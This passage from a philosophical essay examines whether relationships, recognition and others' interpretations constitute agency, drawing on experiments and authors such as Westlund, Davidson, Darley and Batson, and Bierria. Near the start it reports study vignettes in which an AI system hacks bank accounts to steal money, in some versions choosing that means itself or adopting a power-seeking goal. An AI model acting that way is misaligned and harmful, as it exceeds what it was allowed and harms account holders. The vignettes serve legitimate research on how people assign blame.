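Stuart and Kneer designed their fertiliser story to compare different kinds of agent. Jarvis was either an employee, a company or a robot "equipped with artificial intelligence, which can make its own decisions". Jarvis either knew or didn't know about the pollution, and the pollution either made people ill or, because of heavy rain, harmed nobody. Each of 513 participants in the United States read one of the twelve resulting versions.

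Stuart and Kneer measured the size of each effect by partial eta squared (η²), roughly the share of the variation in people's ratings that a factor explains after allowing for the other factors:

| Rating | Effect of the kind of agent | Effect of whether Jarvis knew |
|---|---|---|
| How wrong the action was | 0.001 (not significant) | 0.189 |
| How much blame Jarvis deserved | 0.038 | 0.219 |

Whether Jarvis knew about the pollution mattered far more than whether Jarvis was a human, a company or a robot. People blamed the company about as much as the employee. They blamed the robot somewhat less, especially when the pollution made people ill. They even blamed the robot more when nobody was harmed than when people fell ill. Stuart and Kneer suggest that when harm occurs, people look for a human who can take responsibility. If so, blame ratings partly reflect who could make amends, which makes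 them a poor guide to whether people see the robot as an agent.

People attributed knowledge and desire to all three kinds of agent to a similar degree. To check whether people meant this literally, Stuart and Kneer asked them how far they agreed that Jarvis knew about the pollution, "knew" about it in scare quotes, had information about it or was aware of it. People did not prefer the scare quotes or "had information" for the robot (η² = 0.004 for the interaction between wording and agent), as they should have if they thought that robots only know things in a manner of speaking.

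This is weaker evidence than it seems, because participants in the relevant versions read "Jarvis knows this" in the story itself, so those who agreed that the robot knew were partly repeating what they had read. They also rated each wording separately, and since anyone who knows something has information about it, they had no reason to accept one wording and reject another. Stuart and Kneer themselves cite a study in which about 60% of people said that a robot had no mind when asked directly.

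They also didn't ask whether Jarvis polluted the water intentionally. Kegel and Ghanem (2024), in *You Did That on Purpose!*, tested the side-effect effect itself with a human, a humanoid robot and a more human-like android. The effect appeared for the human and the android but not for the humanoid robot. The usual explanations did not account for the result with the android.

Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, looked at how people divide causal responsibility between an AI system and its user. In their stories, the AI system steals money by hacking bank accounts. Sometimes the user tells it to do this, which is misuse. In other versions the user only asks it to make money and it chooses hacking as the means, or it adopts the goal of gaining power and decides to steal money to achieve it. About 160 people each read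 one version and rated both the AI system and the user from 0 to 100:

| | Causality: AI / user | Effect size | Blame: AI / user | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User chooses goal and means | 62 / 82 | 0.52 | 47 / 87 | 0.96 |
| User chooses goal, AI chooses means | 80 / 51 | 0.69 | 74 / 50 | 0.48 |
| AI chooses goal and means | 78 / 48 | 0.58 | 73 / 49 | 0.44 |

The effect size is the average difference between the two ratings each person gave, divided by the standard deviation of those differences. People assigned more of the responsibility to the AI system when it chose the means, but letting it also choose the goal made no significant further difference.

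Carro and Lagnado then swapped the roles, so that an AI system gave the instructions and a human did the hacking. A human who hacked the banks on the AI's orders received a blame rating of about 87, whereas an AI system that did so on a human's orders had received 47. When the hacker had also chosen hacking as the means, the human received 94 and the AI system 74. So people blamed the human more than the AI system for the same act. Carro and Lagnado suggest that people see the AI system as less autonomous, since a human can refuse an order.

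Another version of the experiment included the company that developed the AI system. People judged the developer to be highly causal and lowered their ratings of the user, but hardly changed their ratings of the AI system. These are all judgments about causes and blame, though, and people can call something a cause without thinking it acted, as when a faulty brake causes a crash.

### From attribution to agency

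Even if norms influence whether people call a side effect intentional, it doesn't follow that norms are part of intentional action, still less of agency. People might overestimate the height of a politician they admire, but their admiration doesn't affect the politician's height. Knobe similarly says that ordinary language is no "court of final appeal", since people might call side effects intentional when they aren't.

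A constitutive theorist therefore needs the further premise that the norms influencing people's judgments about agency also help make those judgments true. Some concepts work this way. Gardeners call a plant a weed partly because they don't want it there, and being unwanted is part of what makes it a weed. But to show that agency is similar, she needs an argument about what agency is, which a survey can't provide. If blame distorts people's answers, or if they only want to avoid excusing the chairman, the premise is false of these judgments. If they are inferring different attitudes, a causal theorist can explain their answers without the premise.

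Even if the premise is true of the chairman's side effects, it doesn't show that norms are part of agency. In both stories, he intentionally starts the programme to make money. On the standard conception, he therefore acts in both, and the only dispute is whether what he does is also intentional under the description "harming the environment" or "helping the environment". The constitutive theorist would still have to show that without norms the chairman wouldn't be doing anything intentionally at all, and Knobe's experiments didn't test this.

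The results would be odd support for Korsgaard in any case. She thinks wrongdoing makes a person less of an agent, but people are more inclined to say that the chairman did something intentionally when he does harm.

Attributing agency to an AI system is also different from the system being an agent. *Point and Network Notions of Artificial Intelligence Agency* (2022) allows that it may be useful to attribute agency to AI systems even if we can't establish strong grounds for thinking they have it. Someone who holds a relational account of AI agency might try to connect the two by arguing that how people treat a system is part of what makes it an agent. She would then have to say which kinds of treatment count. If every attribution counted, Kegel and Ghanem's results would imply that engineers could change what a robot does intentionally just by making it look more human.

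## Do relationships make agency possible, or are they part of it?

People learn how to act from other people. A boy learns to wait his turn because his mother makes him wait, and he learns to plan ahead partly because adults keep asking what he will need tomorrow. Annette Baier called human beings "second persons" because other people formed and cared for each of us before we could do much for ourselves. *Relational approaches to personal autonomy* (Lee, 2023) states that no theory of autonomy seriously denies that agents are to some extent social beings.

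Adults depend on others too. Paul Gauguin left his family to paint in Tahiti, and many people admired this as an act of independence. Lee suggests that they overlook how much his art had depended on his family's support. An individualist can agree that Gauguin's family may have helped him become a painter, but still hold that they were no more part of his painting than the merchant who sold him his canvas. The dispute is about whether relationships are ever part of agency itself, as a second player is part of a duet.

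### Being ready to answer

Philosophers have mostly asked this question about autonomy, which means governing one's life by one's own motives or values. In *Reconsidering Relational Autonomy*, Baumann (2008) calls an account causally relational if, on that account, relationships only help people to develop and exercise autonomy, and constitutively relational if a person's social environment or standing is part of autonomy itself.

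Andrea Westlund accepts the causal claim but doesn't think it shows that autonomy is constitutively relational. One woman might become autonomous because her parents encouraged her to think for herself, while someone else might acquire the same capacity at a strict school or from reading novels. The woman's upbringing explains how she became autonomous, but it gives us no reason to mention other people when we define autonomy.

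Westlund's definition of autonomy mentions relationships. In "Rethinking Relational Autonomy" (2009), she argues that an autonomous person holds herself answerable to outside criticism of the commitments that guide her actions. Thomas Hill's Deferential Wife is a contrasting example. She buys the clothes her husband prefers, invites his guests and moves to a new city for his job. If her deference is what Westlund calls deep in "Reply to Benson, Christman, Rocha, and Stoljar" (2011), then when a friend asks why she gave up her own plans, she takes the friend to be questioning her husband through her.

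Another wife might defer just as much but feel that she owes her friend an answer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Autonomy* explains that Westlund would count this woman as autonomous, even if she found her friend's criticism unconvincing. She could be autonomous even if nobody ever criticised her, because on this account autonomy depends on how she would respond to criticism.

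John Christman doubts that this makes autonomy relational in an interesting way. In a comment published alongside Benson (2011), in *Narrative Self-Understanding and Relational Autonomy*, he points out that Westlund allows the critics to be imaginary. If answering critics matters because it helps a woman check whether she has good reasons for her values, a cleverly programmed machine could ask the questions. She would need real people only if she couldn't check her reasons without them.

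Westlund replies that answerability is more than skill in sorting through reasons. A deferential wife may be able to examine objections and construct arguments, but she doesn't expect herself to do so. An autonomous woman demands this of herself, and Westlund thinks demands are relational. People make them of each other, or of themselves because they are sensitive to what others could legitimately ask.

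This is a good reply to the suggestion that answerability is only a skill. But someone can be ready to answer other people even when there are none, just as a lifeboat crew can be ready to rescue ships when none are at sea. Westlund's account makes the *idea* of other people part of autonomy, but not actual relationships with them. Whether the woman is ready to answer depends only on facts about her, so the account is individualist, although the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy classes it as constitutively relational.

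### Power over one's own life

Marina Oshana argues that autonomy requires not just an attitude but actual power and authority over the things that matter most in a person's life. A medieval serf might reflect carefully on his life and approve of it, but he lacks autonomy on Oshana's account because the lord of the manor controls most of what he does daily. If the lord freed him, he would become more autonomous even if his attitudes stayed the same.

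So on this account, autonomy depends constitutively on something outside the person, though it's less clear that autonomy must depend on other people. Joseph Raz imagined a woman alone on a desert island whom a fierce animal hunts all day. He thought she couldn't be autonomous, because she has no real options beyond staying alive. Perhaps the serf also lacks autonomy because he has too few options, and the lord matters only because he restricts them.

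Christman (2004) objects that accounts like Oshana's build a disputed ideal of social life into the definition of autonomy. Suppose a woman becomes a nun and vows obedience after years of thought, and she can defend her decision to anyone who asks. Oshana's account seems to imply that she gives up much of her autonomy by taking the vow. But reasonable people disagree about whether obedience is a good way to live, and Christman thinks a definition of autonomy shouldn't take sides.

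Oshana could reply that the nun may have chosen well, since autonomy isn't the only thing worth having. This reply is harder to make if a person's autonomy also protects her from hard paternalism, which is interference with a competent person's informed choices for the sake of her own good. Holroyd, in *Relational autonomy and paternalistic interventions*, argues that no account with a constitutive social condition can identify the people who deserve this protection. On such an account, the nun's obedience to her superiors would become a reason to let officials overrule her as well. Humphries (2025), in *Defending Relational Autonomy*, defends accounts like Oshana's against the charge that they encourage paternalism.

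The serf and the nun are both agents, whichever view of autonomy is right. He ploughs and she prays on purpose, and both can say why. According to Natalie Stoljar's chapter *Answerability*, Westlund developed her view in response to an "agency dilemma". Harsh circumstances seem to undermine people's autonomy, but calling people nonautonomous because of their circumstances seems to erase their agency. The dilemma is less troubling if we distinguish autonomy from agency, because we can then say that the serf has little power over his life without denying that he acts. For the same reason, an argument that autonomy requires certain social conditions doesn't show that agency requires them.

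### A morning on an island

To test the claim about agency, imagine two women, Edith and Joan, who live in fishing villages on different islands. They are exactly alike inside, with the same beliefs, desires, plans and skills. One morning everyone else in both villages has gone out to sea, and each woman is mending a net because she wants to fish the next day. Edith's neighbours will be home by evening. Joan's neighbours drowned at dawn, and nobody will ever visit her island again, but she doesn't know this yet.

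| | Joan this morning | Joan after ten years alone |
|---|---|---|
| **Relationships only cause agency** | As much an agent as Edith | Less of an agent only if solitude has damaged her abilities |
| **Readiness to answer others is part of agency** | As much an agent as Edith | Less of an agent if she has lost this readiness |
| **Actual relationships are part of agency** | Less of an agent than Edith, or not one | Less of an agent, even if her abilities are intact |

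The middle row applies Westlund's account of autonomy to agency. Oshana's account is also about autonomy. It might imply that Joan has lost some autonomy because she has fewer options, but nobody has taken control of her life as the lord took control of the serf's.

People can gain or lose some statuses because of distant events they haven't heard about. If Joan's husband was in one of the boats, she has been a widow since dawn. So the verdict in the last row, that Joan lost some of her agency because of the accident, isn't impossible. But it is hard to believe, because she is mending her net for the same reason as Edith, works around the same snags and would give the same answer if anyone asked what she was doing.

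We can't determine by experiment which account is correct. Suppose researchers deprived people of company for a year and found that they became worse at making plans and keeping to them. Someone who thinks relationships only cause agency would say company had been sustaining these abilities, while someone who thinks relationships are part of agency would say the researchers had removed part of it and the other parts then suffered. If the abilities survived, the first person would conclude that agency can exist without company, and the second that agency involves more than these abilities.

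They disagree most clearly about Joan on the first morning, and no test of what she can do would distinguish her from Edith. Experiments could still show how badly people's abilities suffer without company, which matters more to someone designing a prison or a nursing home than whether company is part of agency.

### From connection to constitution

It is easy to mistake a cause of agency for a part of it, and Fred Adams and Kenneth Aizawa have warned against this kind of mistake in accounts of the mind. In 1998 Andy Clark and David Chalmers described Otto, a man with Alzheimer's disease who looks up addresses in a notebook he keeps, and argued that the notebook is part of his mind. Adams and Aizawa objected that a close causal connection, or coupling, between a person and an object doesn't make the object part of the person's thinking. A kidney, for instance, can filter blood only because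 the heart pumps blood through it, but the heart does none of the filtering.

Clark replied that he didn't think coupling was enough, and that the notebook counted because it did the same job for Otto that memory does for other people. A relational theorist could similarly argue that other people do a job that belongs to agency, but she would have to say what the job is and why it belongs there. It wouldn't be enough to point out that people constantly influence one another, or that a person couldn't cope without her friends.

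In *Agency*, the political theorist Sharon Krause says that agency depends "in a constitutive way" on how others respond. Her example is that she can't begin a course by stepping up to the lectern unless her students treat this as the beginning. That seems right about beginning a course, but if her students all walked out, she would still have stepped up to the lectern intentionally.

Krause thinks agency includes having an effect on the world, and so depends on material things as well as people. Her voice can have an effect in a lecture room only because air carries the sound. If everything that helps her have an effect is part of her agency, then so is the air. It seems better to say that she needs air to be heard, but that other people's responses are part of some of the things she does.

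### Davidson's triangle

Davidson had already tied thought to language. From 1982 onwards, he developed an argument, which he called triangulation, that thought also requires communication with someone else. This argument doesn't rely on coupling alone.

Suppose a child says "table" whenever she sees a table. Light from the table stimulates her retinas, which send signals to her brain. All of these events help to cause her to say the word, so why is she talking about the table and not about her retinas? Davidson's answer is that her teacher also responds to tables, and to the child's saying "table". If we draw a line from each of them towards what they are responding to, the lines meet at the table and not at a retina, because the teacher and the child have different retinas.

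The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A belief or intention must be about something in particular, and its typical causes help to settle what it is about.
2. If a creature has only ever responded to things by itself, nothing settles which of the many causes of its response it is thinking about.
3. A second creature that responds both to the same thing and to the first creature's response can pick out a cause that they share.
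4. A thinker must also understand that she can be wrong, and she can get this idea by noticing when her responses and someone else's come apart.
5. They must communicate in order to compare their responses in this way.
6. So nobody can have beliefs or intentions unless she has communicated with someone else.

Davidson thought that beliefs and intentions cause intentional actions. If so, a person who had never communicated with anyone couldn't act intentionally, because her thoughts wouldn't be about anything. A child would therefore need someone in a teacher's position for her thoughts to be about anything, as well as to learn a useful skill.

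The second step is doubtful. A cat that stalks a bird sees it from the left, then from above, then half hidden by a leaf. The pattern on the cat's retinas changes each time but the bird stays the same, so the cat's own movements may be enough to settle that it is responding to the bird rather than to the pattern. Davidson could answer that the cat still lacks the idea that it might be wrong. That may be true, but the cat can pounce on a dead leaf by mistake without having the idea of a mistake.

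Even if the argument succeeds, it doesn't imply that Joan loses anything when her neighbours drown. She communicated with other people as a child, and that seems to be enough. Davidson thought a thinker's past could matter in this way. In 1987 he imagined lightning turning a tree in a swamp, by chance, into an exact physical replica of him. He denied that the replica would have thoughts, because it had never learned words or encountered things. So an agent might depend on other people constitutively, as a footprint depends on a foot, and yet no longer need them.

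### Agency as a status

In *Hegel's Practical Philosophy* (2008), Robert Pippin interprets G. W. F. Hegel as holding that being a free, rational agent is a kind of social status, like being a citizen or a professor, which people have because they recognise one another as having it. An agent therefore needs this recognition as well as company in childhood. On this view, acting freely involves being able to justify what one does, and a reason can justify an action only within a community that accepts it as a justification. A knight who fought a duel to restore his honour could justify himself to other knights, but nobody today would accept the same explanation from a man who drew a sword on someone for jumping the queue in a supermarket.

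Hegel also thought recognition had to be mutual. In the *Phenomenology of Spirit* (1807), he describes a master who forces a bondsman to acknowledge him. The master gains little from this, because he doesn't regard the bondsman as someone whose judgement counts.

Pippin's claim is most plausible for this demanding kind of agency. A toddler who knocks over a tower of bricks to hear the crash does so on purpose, even though she can't justify it in terms that a community accepts. Pippin can accept this and say that he is describing a kind of agency she may develop later.

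More generally, Berdini claims that being a human agent means taking part in a network of relationships and practices of accountability for what one does. He also claims that a person's agency partly consists in where she stands in that network and in the quality of her relationships "as perceived by the agent herself". So a person can be more or less of an agent, depending on how others treat her and how she experiences that treatment.

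Some of Berdini's evidence supports only a causal version of these claims. She argues from Pickard's patients that people must take part in relationships of accountability to exercise their abilities successfully, and probably to develop them at all. She also cites Richard Ryan and Edward Deci's finding that people's motivation and well-being depend on feeling autonomous, competent and connected to others. She calls recognition "an empirical necessity" in the process that constitutes agency, but food is also empirically necessary for agency without being part of what agency is.

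Berdini also compares actions with speech acts, which fits a constitutive claim better. You haven't made a bet until someone accepts it, so the other person's acceptance is part of making the bet. But some actions, such as Joan mending her net, don't require anyone's acceptance.

The words "as perceived by the agent herself" matter in Joan's case. On the first morning she still believes that her neighbours respect her and will be home for supper. If only the perceived quality of her relationships counts, her agency is unchanged until she learns of the accident. Berdini's second claim would then be closer to Westlund's view than it first appears, since it would depend on Joan's state of mind. If the actual relationships count as well, her agency shrank at dawn, before she learned of the accident.

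### Recognised by whom?

Joan is a problem for Berdini's first claim even after she learns what has happened, because she will go on fishing, repairing her hut and planning for the winter. Berdini might say that Joan is still an agent because other people recognised her in the past. But if Joan could lose every relationship and keep her agency, current participation isn't what makes her an agent. Berdini might instead say that others *would* recognise Joan if they met her. But they would recognise her because of what she can do, which an individualist thinks is already enough for agency. Berdini herself says only that we are "nearly always" born into a social world. A child who was an exception and somehow survived alone would presumably still gather berries on purpose.

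The view that recognition makes someone an agent may also lead to a regress, because it seems that only agents can recognise others. If Edith is an agent because her mother recognised her, someone must have recognised her mother, and so on back to the first agents, whom nobody could have recognised. Hegel's idea of mutual recognition suggests that two people could become agents together, just as a couple become spouses at the same moment. But a couple can make their vows before they are married, and it is less clear what two beings could do to recognise each other before either was an agent.

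A better answer, from Berdini, is that people are born with certain capacities for agency and "cannot help but act". Those close to a baby respond to this minimal agency, and as she grows, their recognition helps her develop a richer kind. This stops the regress and is probably a good description of how children grow up. It also means that the simplest kind of agency comes before recognition, so recognition can't be part of what makes *every* agent an agent.

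Communities can also be mistaken about who is an agent. If a village holds its river responsible for floods and demands explanations from it, the river still isn't an agent. By contrast, if everyone in the village accepts certain shells as money, the shells are money. Pippin can say that the river isn't an agent because it can't recognise the villagers in return. That is true, but the natural explanation is that the river has no beliefs or intentions, which is a fact about the river itself.

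A community can make the opposite mistake by refusing to recognise people who are agents. Slaveholders treated the people they enslaved as property, yet these people planned escapes, taught one another to read and deliberately worked slowly. A defender of Pippin could point out that slaveholders did recognise enslaved people as agents in practice, since they gave them orders and punished them for disobeying. But this recognition was grudging and partial, while the people who planned escapes were full agents.

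Berdini answers that recognition is selective. A person is an agent because some people recognise her, even if others do not, and the people who matter most are those close to her, such as parents, siblings and friends. When others deny that she is an agent, the denial usually "misfires", a term Berdini borrows from J. L. Austin, who used it for speech acts that fail to take effect, such as naming a ship without the authority to do so. Berdini draws here on Alisa Bierria's work on people whose intentions others systematically misread.

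This reply works for many real cases. An enslaved woman whose owner saw her as a tool might have had a husband who asked what she thought they should do and listened to her answer. One person who takes you seriously also seems able to make up for a great deal of contempt from everyone else.

But the reply makes recognition too easy to get. If recognition by one devoted person were enough, a fisherman who scolds his boat for letting him down could make it an agent. Berdini can exclude the boat because she also requires an agent to have certain capacities to some degree, but we still need to know what recognition adds for people who already have those capacities. It gives them support and the standing with others that they need to do things like testify in court or make a contract. Both matter a great deal, but support is a cause of agency, and a person can be an agent without that standing.

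Berdini also has to say whose recognition counts. Suppose a young woman's parents decide everything for her, and the only person who takes her seriously is a stranger she talks to on a train. Berdini says the relevant people are those concerned for her agency, which favours the stranger over the parents. But the stranger can be concerned for her agency only if the young woman already has some.

Some people have no one to recognise them as agents. A prisoner in solitary confinement may have guards who treat him as cargo and a family who think he is dead. If he secretly scratches a calendar into the wall, he still acts intentionally. The guards wrong him partly because he is an agent and they treat him as if he weren't. On Berdini's account, it is hard to see what they get wrong about him unless someone else recognises him, but whether they are mistaken shouldn't depend on that.

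## How far do circumstances and other people's interpretations settle what someone does?

An agent's surroundings may help to settle what she does, even if they don't settle whether she is an agent. A prisoner whom nobody recognises as an agent can still scratch a calendar into his wall on purpose. But suppose a hospital doctor signs a form for a drug at the end of a twenty-hour shift. The shift has weakened her capacities, so she might overlook a note about the patient's allergy. If the pharmacy is shut, she also has fewer options, because she can't get him the drug tonight however alert she is. And if a tribunal suspended her licence an hour ago without telling her, she has signed the form but hasn't prescribed anything, so the tribunal's decision has changed which act she performs.

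An individualist can easily accept that long shifts and closed pharmacies affect what doctors do. The suspended licence is a harder case, because the doctor did not prescribe the drug, even though her intention and the movement of her hand were the same as if she had.

### Seminarians in a hurry

*From Jerusalem to Jericho* (Darley and Batson, 1973) provides the best-known evidence that small changes in circumstances affect behaviour. Darley and Batson asked students at Princeton Theological Seminary to prepare a short talk and walk to the next building to record it. On the way, each student passed a man slumped in a doorway, who coughed twice and groaned. Some students were going to talk about jobs for seminary graduates, and others about the parable of the Good Samaritan, in which a traveller helps an injured stranger after two religious officials walk past.

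Before each student set out, an assistant told him how much time he had:

| What the assistant said | Students who offered help |
|---|---|
| It would be a few minutes before they were ready for him | 5 of 8 (63%) |
| They were ready for him now | 10 of 22 (45%) |
| He was late and should hurry | 1 of 10 (10%) |

These counts are inferred from the paper's percentages and its total of 16 helpers among 40 students. With groups this small, one more helper among the hurried students would have doubled their rate of helping. The topic of the talk made no significant difference, although 53% of the students assigned the parable offered help, compared with 29% of the others. A larger study might have found that the topic mattered too.

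Hurrying seems to have affected the students in more than one way. Afterwards, almost all of them mentioned the man as someone who might have needed help, but some said they hadn't seen it that way as they passed him. For these students, hurry interfered with a capacity, since it kept them from realising they had a decision to make. Others arrived looking anxious, and Darley and Batson think they felt torn between helping the man and helping the experimenter, who was relying on them to be on time. These students noticed the man, but being in a hurry gave them more reason not to stop. Either way, each student who walked past was intentionally walking to the next building.

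### Coins and character

Being late is at least a reason to keep walking. It would be more disturbing if people's behaviour depended on things that gave them no reason to act. In 1972 Alice Isen and Paula Levin reported that finding a coin in a phone booth made people much more likely to help someone who had dropped some papers. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empirical Approaches to Moral Character* (2016), 88% of those who found a dime helped, compared with 4% of those who didn't.

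Other researchers had trouble repeating this result. Blevins and Murphy repeated the phone-booth study in 1974 and found no link between finding a dime and helping. Levin and Isen ran a follow-up in which people could post a letter that someone seemed to have lost, and FORRT's *Further Studies on the Effect of Feeling Good on Helping* lists a failed replication of it by Weyant and Clark in 1976. Many other experiments have found that people in a good mood help more, so mood probably makes some difference, but a gap as large as the original one is hard to believe.

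In *Lack of Character* (2002), John Doris used experiments like these to argue that most people don't have traits such as compassion, if a compassionate person is someone who reliably helps across very different circumstances. He accepted that a few people might be truly compassionate, and that people have narrower, "local" traits. For example, a man might reliably help his colleagues but ignore strangers in the street.

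Many defenders of virtue reply that they never thought virtue was common. Others argue that a hurried seminarian may have been balancing compassion against punctuality and his promise to the experimenter, as a sensible person would. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Psychology* points out that this explanation doesn't fit the students who failed to notice the man's need. It also doesn't fit the coin study, since nobody would give "I hadn't found a dime" as a reason for not helping.

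In a more recent reply, *A plague on both your houses*, Alfano argues that the most troubling findings, in which trivial features of a situation influence people more than their traits do, replicate badly or not at all. He cites research in which eight features of situations explain between 24% and 74% of the variation in people's behaviour, compared with 3% to 18% for personality traits. But these features include whether there is a job to do, whether someone might blame you and whether you could get away with a lie, all of which can give a person reasons, even if some are bad ones.

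Doris can answer that his argument rests on a broad pattern, not on any one experiment. In another study from the period, 70% of people who were alone went to help a woman who seemed to have had an accident in the next room, but only 7% of those sitting with a stranger who ignored her did so. Bystanders look better in the street camera recordings of 219 public conflicts that Philpot and colleagues examined in 2019. At least one bystander intervened in about 91% of the conflicts. But on average about sixteen bystanders were present and fewer than four intervened, so both Doris and his critics could find some support in these results.

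This dispute is about how good or consistent people are, and its outcome matters less to whether they act. If finding a dime did put a woman in a good mood, and she then noticed the dropped papers and wanted to help, that desire would still be why she picked them up. A causal theory requires her desire to explain what she does, but it doesn't require her to know where the desire came from. The theory would have more trouble if coins and smells moved people's hands without working through their desires or beliefs, but the experiments don't suggest that.

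### Abilities that depend on the setting

In *Building Better Beings* (2013), Manuel Vargas argues that being responsible for what you do requires an ability to recognise moral considerations and respond to them. He doubts that this is a single ability that stays the same in all circumstances. Someone who quickly sees that a colleague needs help may be slower to notice when running late. Vargas therefore rejects what he calls atomism, the view that we can describe the abilities needed for responsibility by looking at a person in isolation from their surroundings.

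A seminarian's ability to respond to the man in the doorway depends on which circumstances we consider, as control does in Shepherd's account. The seminarian might do badly if we consider only occasions when he is late, but well if we include quiet afternoons.

An individualist might reply that a violinist doesn't lose her skill when someone hides her violin, only the opportunity to use it. This reply doesn't fit the seminarian very well, because he had everything he needed. The man was right in front of him, and he still didn't see that he should stop.

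A better reply asks how being late affected the student. Suppose the assistant told a student to take his time, but he misread his watch and rushed off thinking he was late. He would presumably be as likely to overlook the man as a student who really was late. If so, what he does depends on his state of mind, and it depends on his surroundings only causally, because they help to produce that state. Vargas's claim may still be true of abilities that involve using things around us, such as a navigator's ability to find her position from a chart. But this wouldn't show that agency depends on relations to other people, since a chart isn't a person.

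The practical side of Vargas's view still holds despite this reply. If people respond to reasons better in some settings than in others, those who design schools and workplaces can make students and workers more or less able to act well. For example, a hospital that keeps doctors awake for twenty hours shares the blame for their mistakes.

In *Talking to Our Selves* (2015), Doris gives other people a larger role. He thinks people exercise agency when their behaviour expresses their values, and that they manage this largely by explaining themselves to one another, even when their explanations are inaccurate. A man who tells his friends that he quit smoking for his children may be wrong about why he quit, but saying so makes it harder for him to start again. This is a plausible account of how people come to live by their values, but it doesn't imply that the man needs his friends to refuse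 a cigarette on purpose.

### Acting under orders

Orders change a person's circumstances more directly than hurry does. In one version of Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments, 65% of participants obeyed an experimenter's orders to keep giving another person electric shocks, up to a level they believed could kill. The shocks were fake. In another version, two experimenters gave contradictory orders, and participants stopped almost at once.

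People who have done terrible things under orders sometimes say they didn't feel responsible. In "Coercion Changes the Sense of Agency in the Human Brain" (2016), Emilie Caspar and colleagues tested whether orders affect how people experience their actions. Volunteers worked in pairs, and one could press a key that took a small sum of money from her partner or gave her partner a real, mildly painful shock. On some trials she chose freely whether to do this, and on others an experimenter told her what to do. A tone followed each key press after a fraction of a second, and she estimated the length of the gap.

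Caspar and colleagues asked volunteers to judge the gap between an action and the tone it produced. People tend to underestimate the time between a voluntary movement and its effect, and many psychologists use this underestimate as an indirect measure of the sense of agency, the feeling of controlling what you do and, through it, what happens. Volunteers judged the gap to be longer when they were following orders than when they chose freely, and their brains responded less strongly to the tone. The researchers concluded that coercion reduces the sense of agency.

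Some psychologists dispute this measure because they think the shortening reflects a belief that one event caused another rather than a feeling of control. But even if it measures the sense of agency perfectly, having that sense is different from having agency. A gambler who blows on his dice may feel that he controls how they land, though he doesn't. A volunteer who obeyed an order may have felt less in control than usual, but she understood the instruction, chose to follow it and pressed the right key. The order helps explain her key press because she acted on it, and it would not explain a mere twitch of her hand.

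The orders changed her options, because refusing meant defying someone in charge. That might make her less blameworthy, but it doesn't make the key press any less intentional.

### Looting or finding

Other people's interpretations might help settle what an agent does, as well as affecting the agent's abilities and options. After Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans in 2005, news agencies published two photographs of people wading through chest-deep water with food. One showed a young Black man, and its caption said he had been looting a grocery store. The other showed two light-skinned people, and its caption said they had found bread and soda at a grocery store. Many readers saw the captions side by side online and attributed the difference to racism.

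Bierria (2014), in *Missing in Action*, uses such cases to argue that an agent authors her intention through her own practical reasoning, but that other people also author it when they interpret what she does, which Bierria calls social authoring. Readers who see the young man as a looter attribute a criminal intention to him, while those who see the couple as finding food take them to be trying to survive. When people interpret one another in ways that help to justify domination, social authoring systematically distorts the intentions of some agents.

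The people in the photographs may not have done quite the same thing. One photographer reported seeing the young man go into the store and come out with goods, while the other thought the couple had picked up food that was floating away. But taking food from a flooded store in an emergency isn't obviously looting, and a reader with only the photographs couldn't have known about the difference. To set that difference aside, suppose that all three people did exactly the same thing for the same reason.

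The claim that others partly authored the young man's intention could mean two things. It could mean that they settled what the public took his intention to be. This is surely true, and it could have serious consequences, since police officers who think a man is looting may arrest or shoot him. The claim could also mean that they helped settle what his intention actually was. On this reading, his intention would have been partly to loot because an editor called him a looter, whatever he had in mind as he waded home.

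The second reading is hard to reconcile with Bierria's own complaint. A caption can distort a man's intention only if he has one. And if the caption really made him a looter, it would be accurate, so he couldn't object that it was false. The injustice seems to depend on the editor being wrong about what he was doing.

Bierria also rejects the idea that people have diminished agency when others refuse to recognise their intentions. She thinks this idea hides the agency that people exercise despite oppression, or through it. This is a good objection to measuring a person's agency by how well others interpret her. Berdini likewise treats such cases, which she calls socially displaced agency, as genuine agency.

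Other people's interpretations can settle what someone did when rules give them that effect. A defender of social authoring could cite a football referee, whose ruling that a player scored makes the goal count even if the ball never quite crossed the line. But no rule gave photo editors the authority to decide who was looting. Even a court has less power than the referee, because an innocent man it convicts of theft still hasn't stolen anything.

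### The manager's orders

Some acts seem to fail if other people don't respond to them in the right way. In "Performative Force, Convention, and Discursive Injustice" (2014), Quill Kukla describes Celia, a floor manager at a factory where nearly all the workers are men. Her job entitles her to give them orders, and she does so politely and clearly. Because she is a woman, they take her to be asking for favours. They comply if they feel like it and think her rude if she insists.

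J. L. Austin used the word "uptake" for an audience's understanding of what a speaker is doing. Kukla gives uptake a large role in settling what the speaker does, and concludes that Celia, a manager, doesn't manage to give orders. She says what a male manager would say, with the same authority and intention, but she ends up making requests because of how the workers receive her words. An order creates an obligation to comply, whereas a request leaves people free to refuse. So the workers' prejudice keeps her from doing something her job entitles her to do.

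One might object that Celia did give an order, and that the workers misunderstood or disobeyed it. Kukla's account seems to excuse the workers too easily, since nobody can disobey a request. If the factory owner asked why a machine was still running, "She only requested it" would be a poor excuse. It is more natural to say that the company's rules make Celia's words an order, just as a law can bind people who refuse to take it seriously.

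Perhaps both descriptions are partly right. Celia has the formal authority to give orders, and the owner could discipline anyone who ignored her. But if no worker ever treats what she says as binding, and no one above them ever backs her up, it is hard to see in what sense she has authority. Giving orders in that factory would then depend on how people generally respond, but not on how one worker reacts on one occasion.

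Marriage depends more plainly on other people. A woman can't marry a man who doesn't consent, and in most countries she also needs an official or a witness. If the official is an impostor, the couple may not have married, even though they meant their vows. Their acts, like those of the doctor with the suspended licence, constitutively depend on what other people do or have done, so an individualist would be wrong to say that facts about the agent alone settle every act she performs.

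But the couple still said their vows on purpose, the doctor signed her name, and Celia told the men to turn off the machine. People perform socially constituted acts by doing other things, and they can still have done those things when the social act fails. The failure of uptake is so frustrating for Celia because she has done her part and can't complete the act without the workers.

### Running to the car

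Walking and running don't seem to need uptake, but a story Krause tells might suggest otherwise. As a student, she raised money door to door with a young Black man she calls David. One evening he was late for his lift home from a wealthy white suburb of Boston, and the manager told him he could at least have run to the car. David answered that if he ran there, people would think he had stolen a television, and the manager would be collecting him from the police station. Krause says that, for David, arousing suspicion was part of the act of running.

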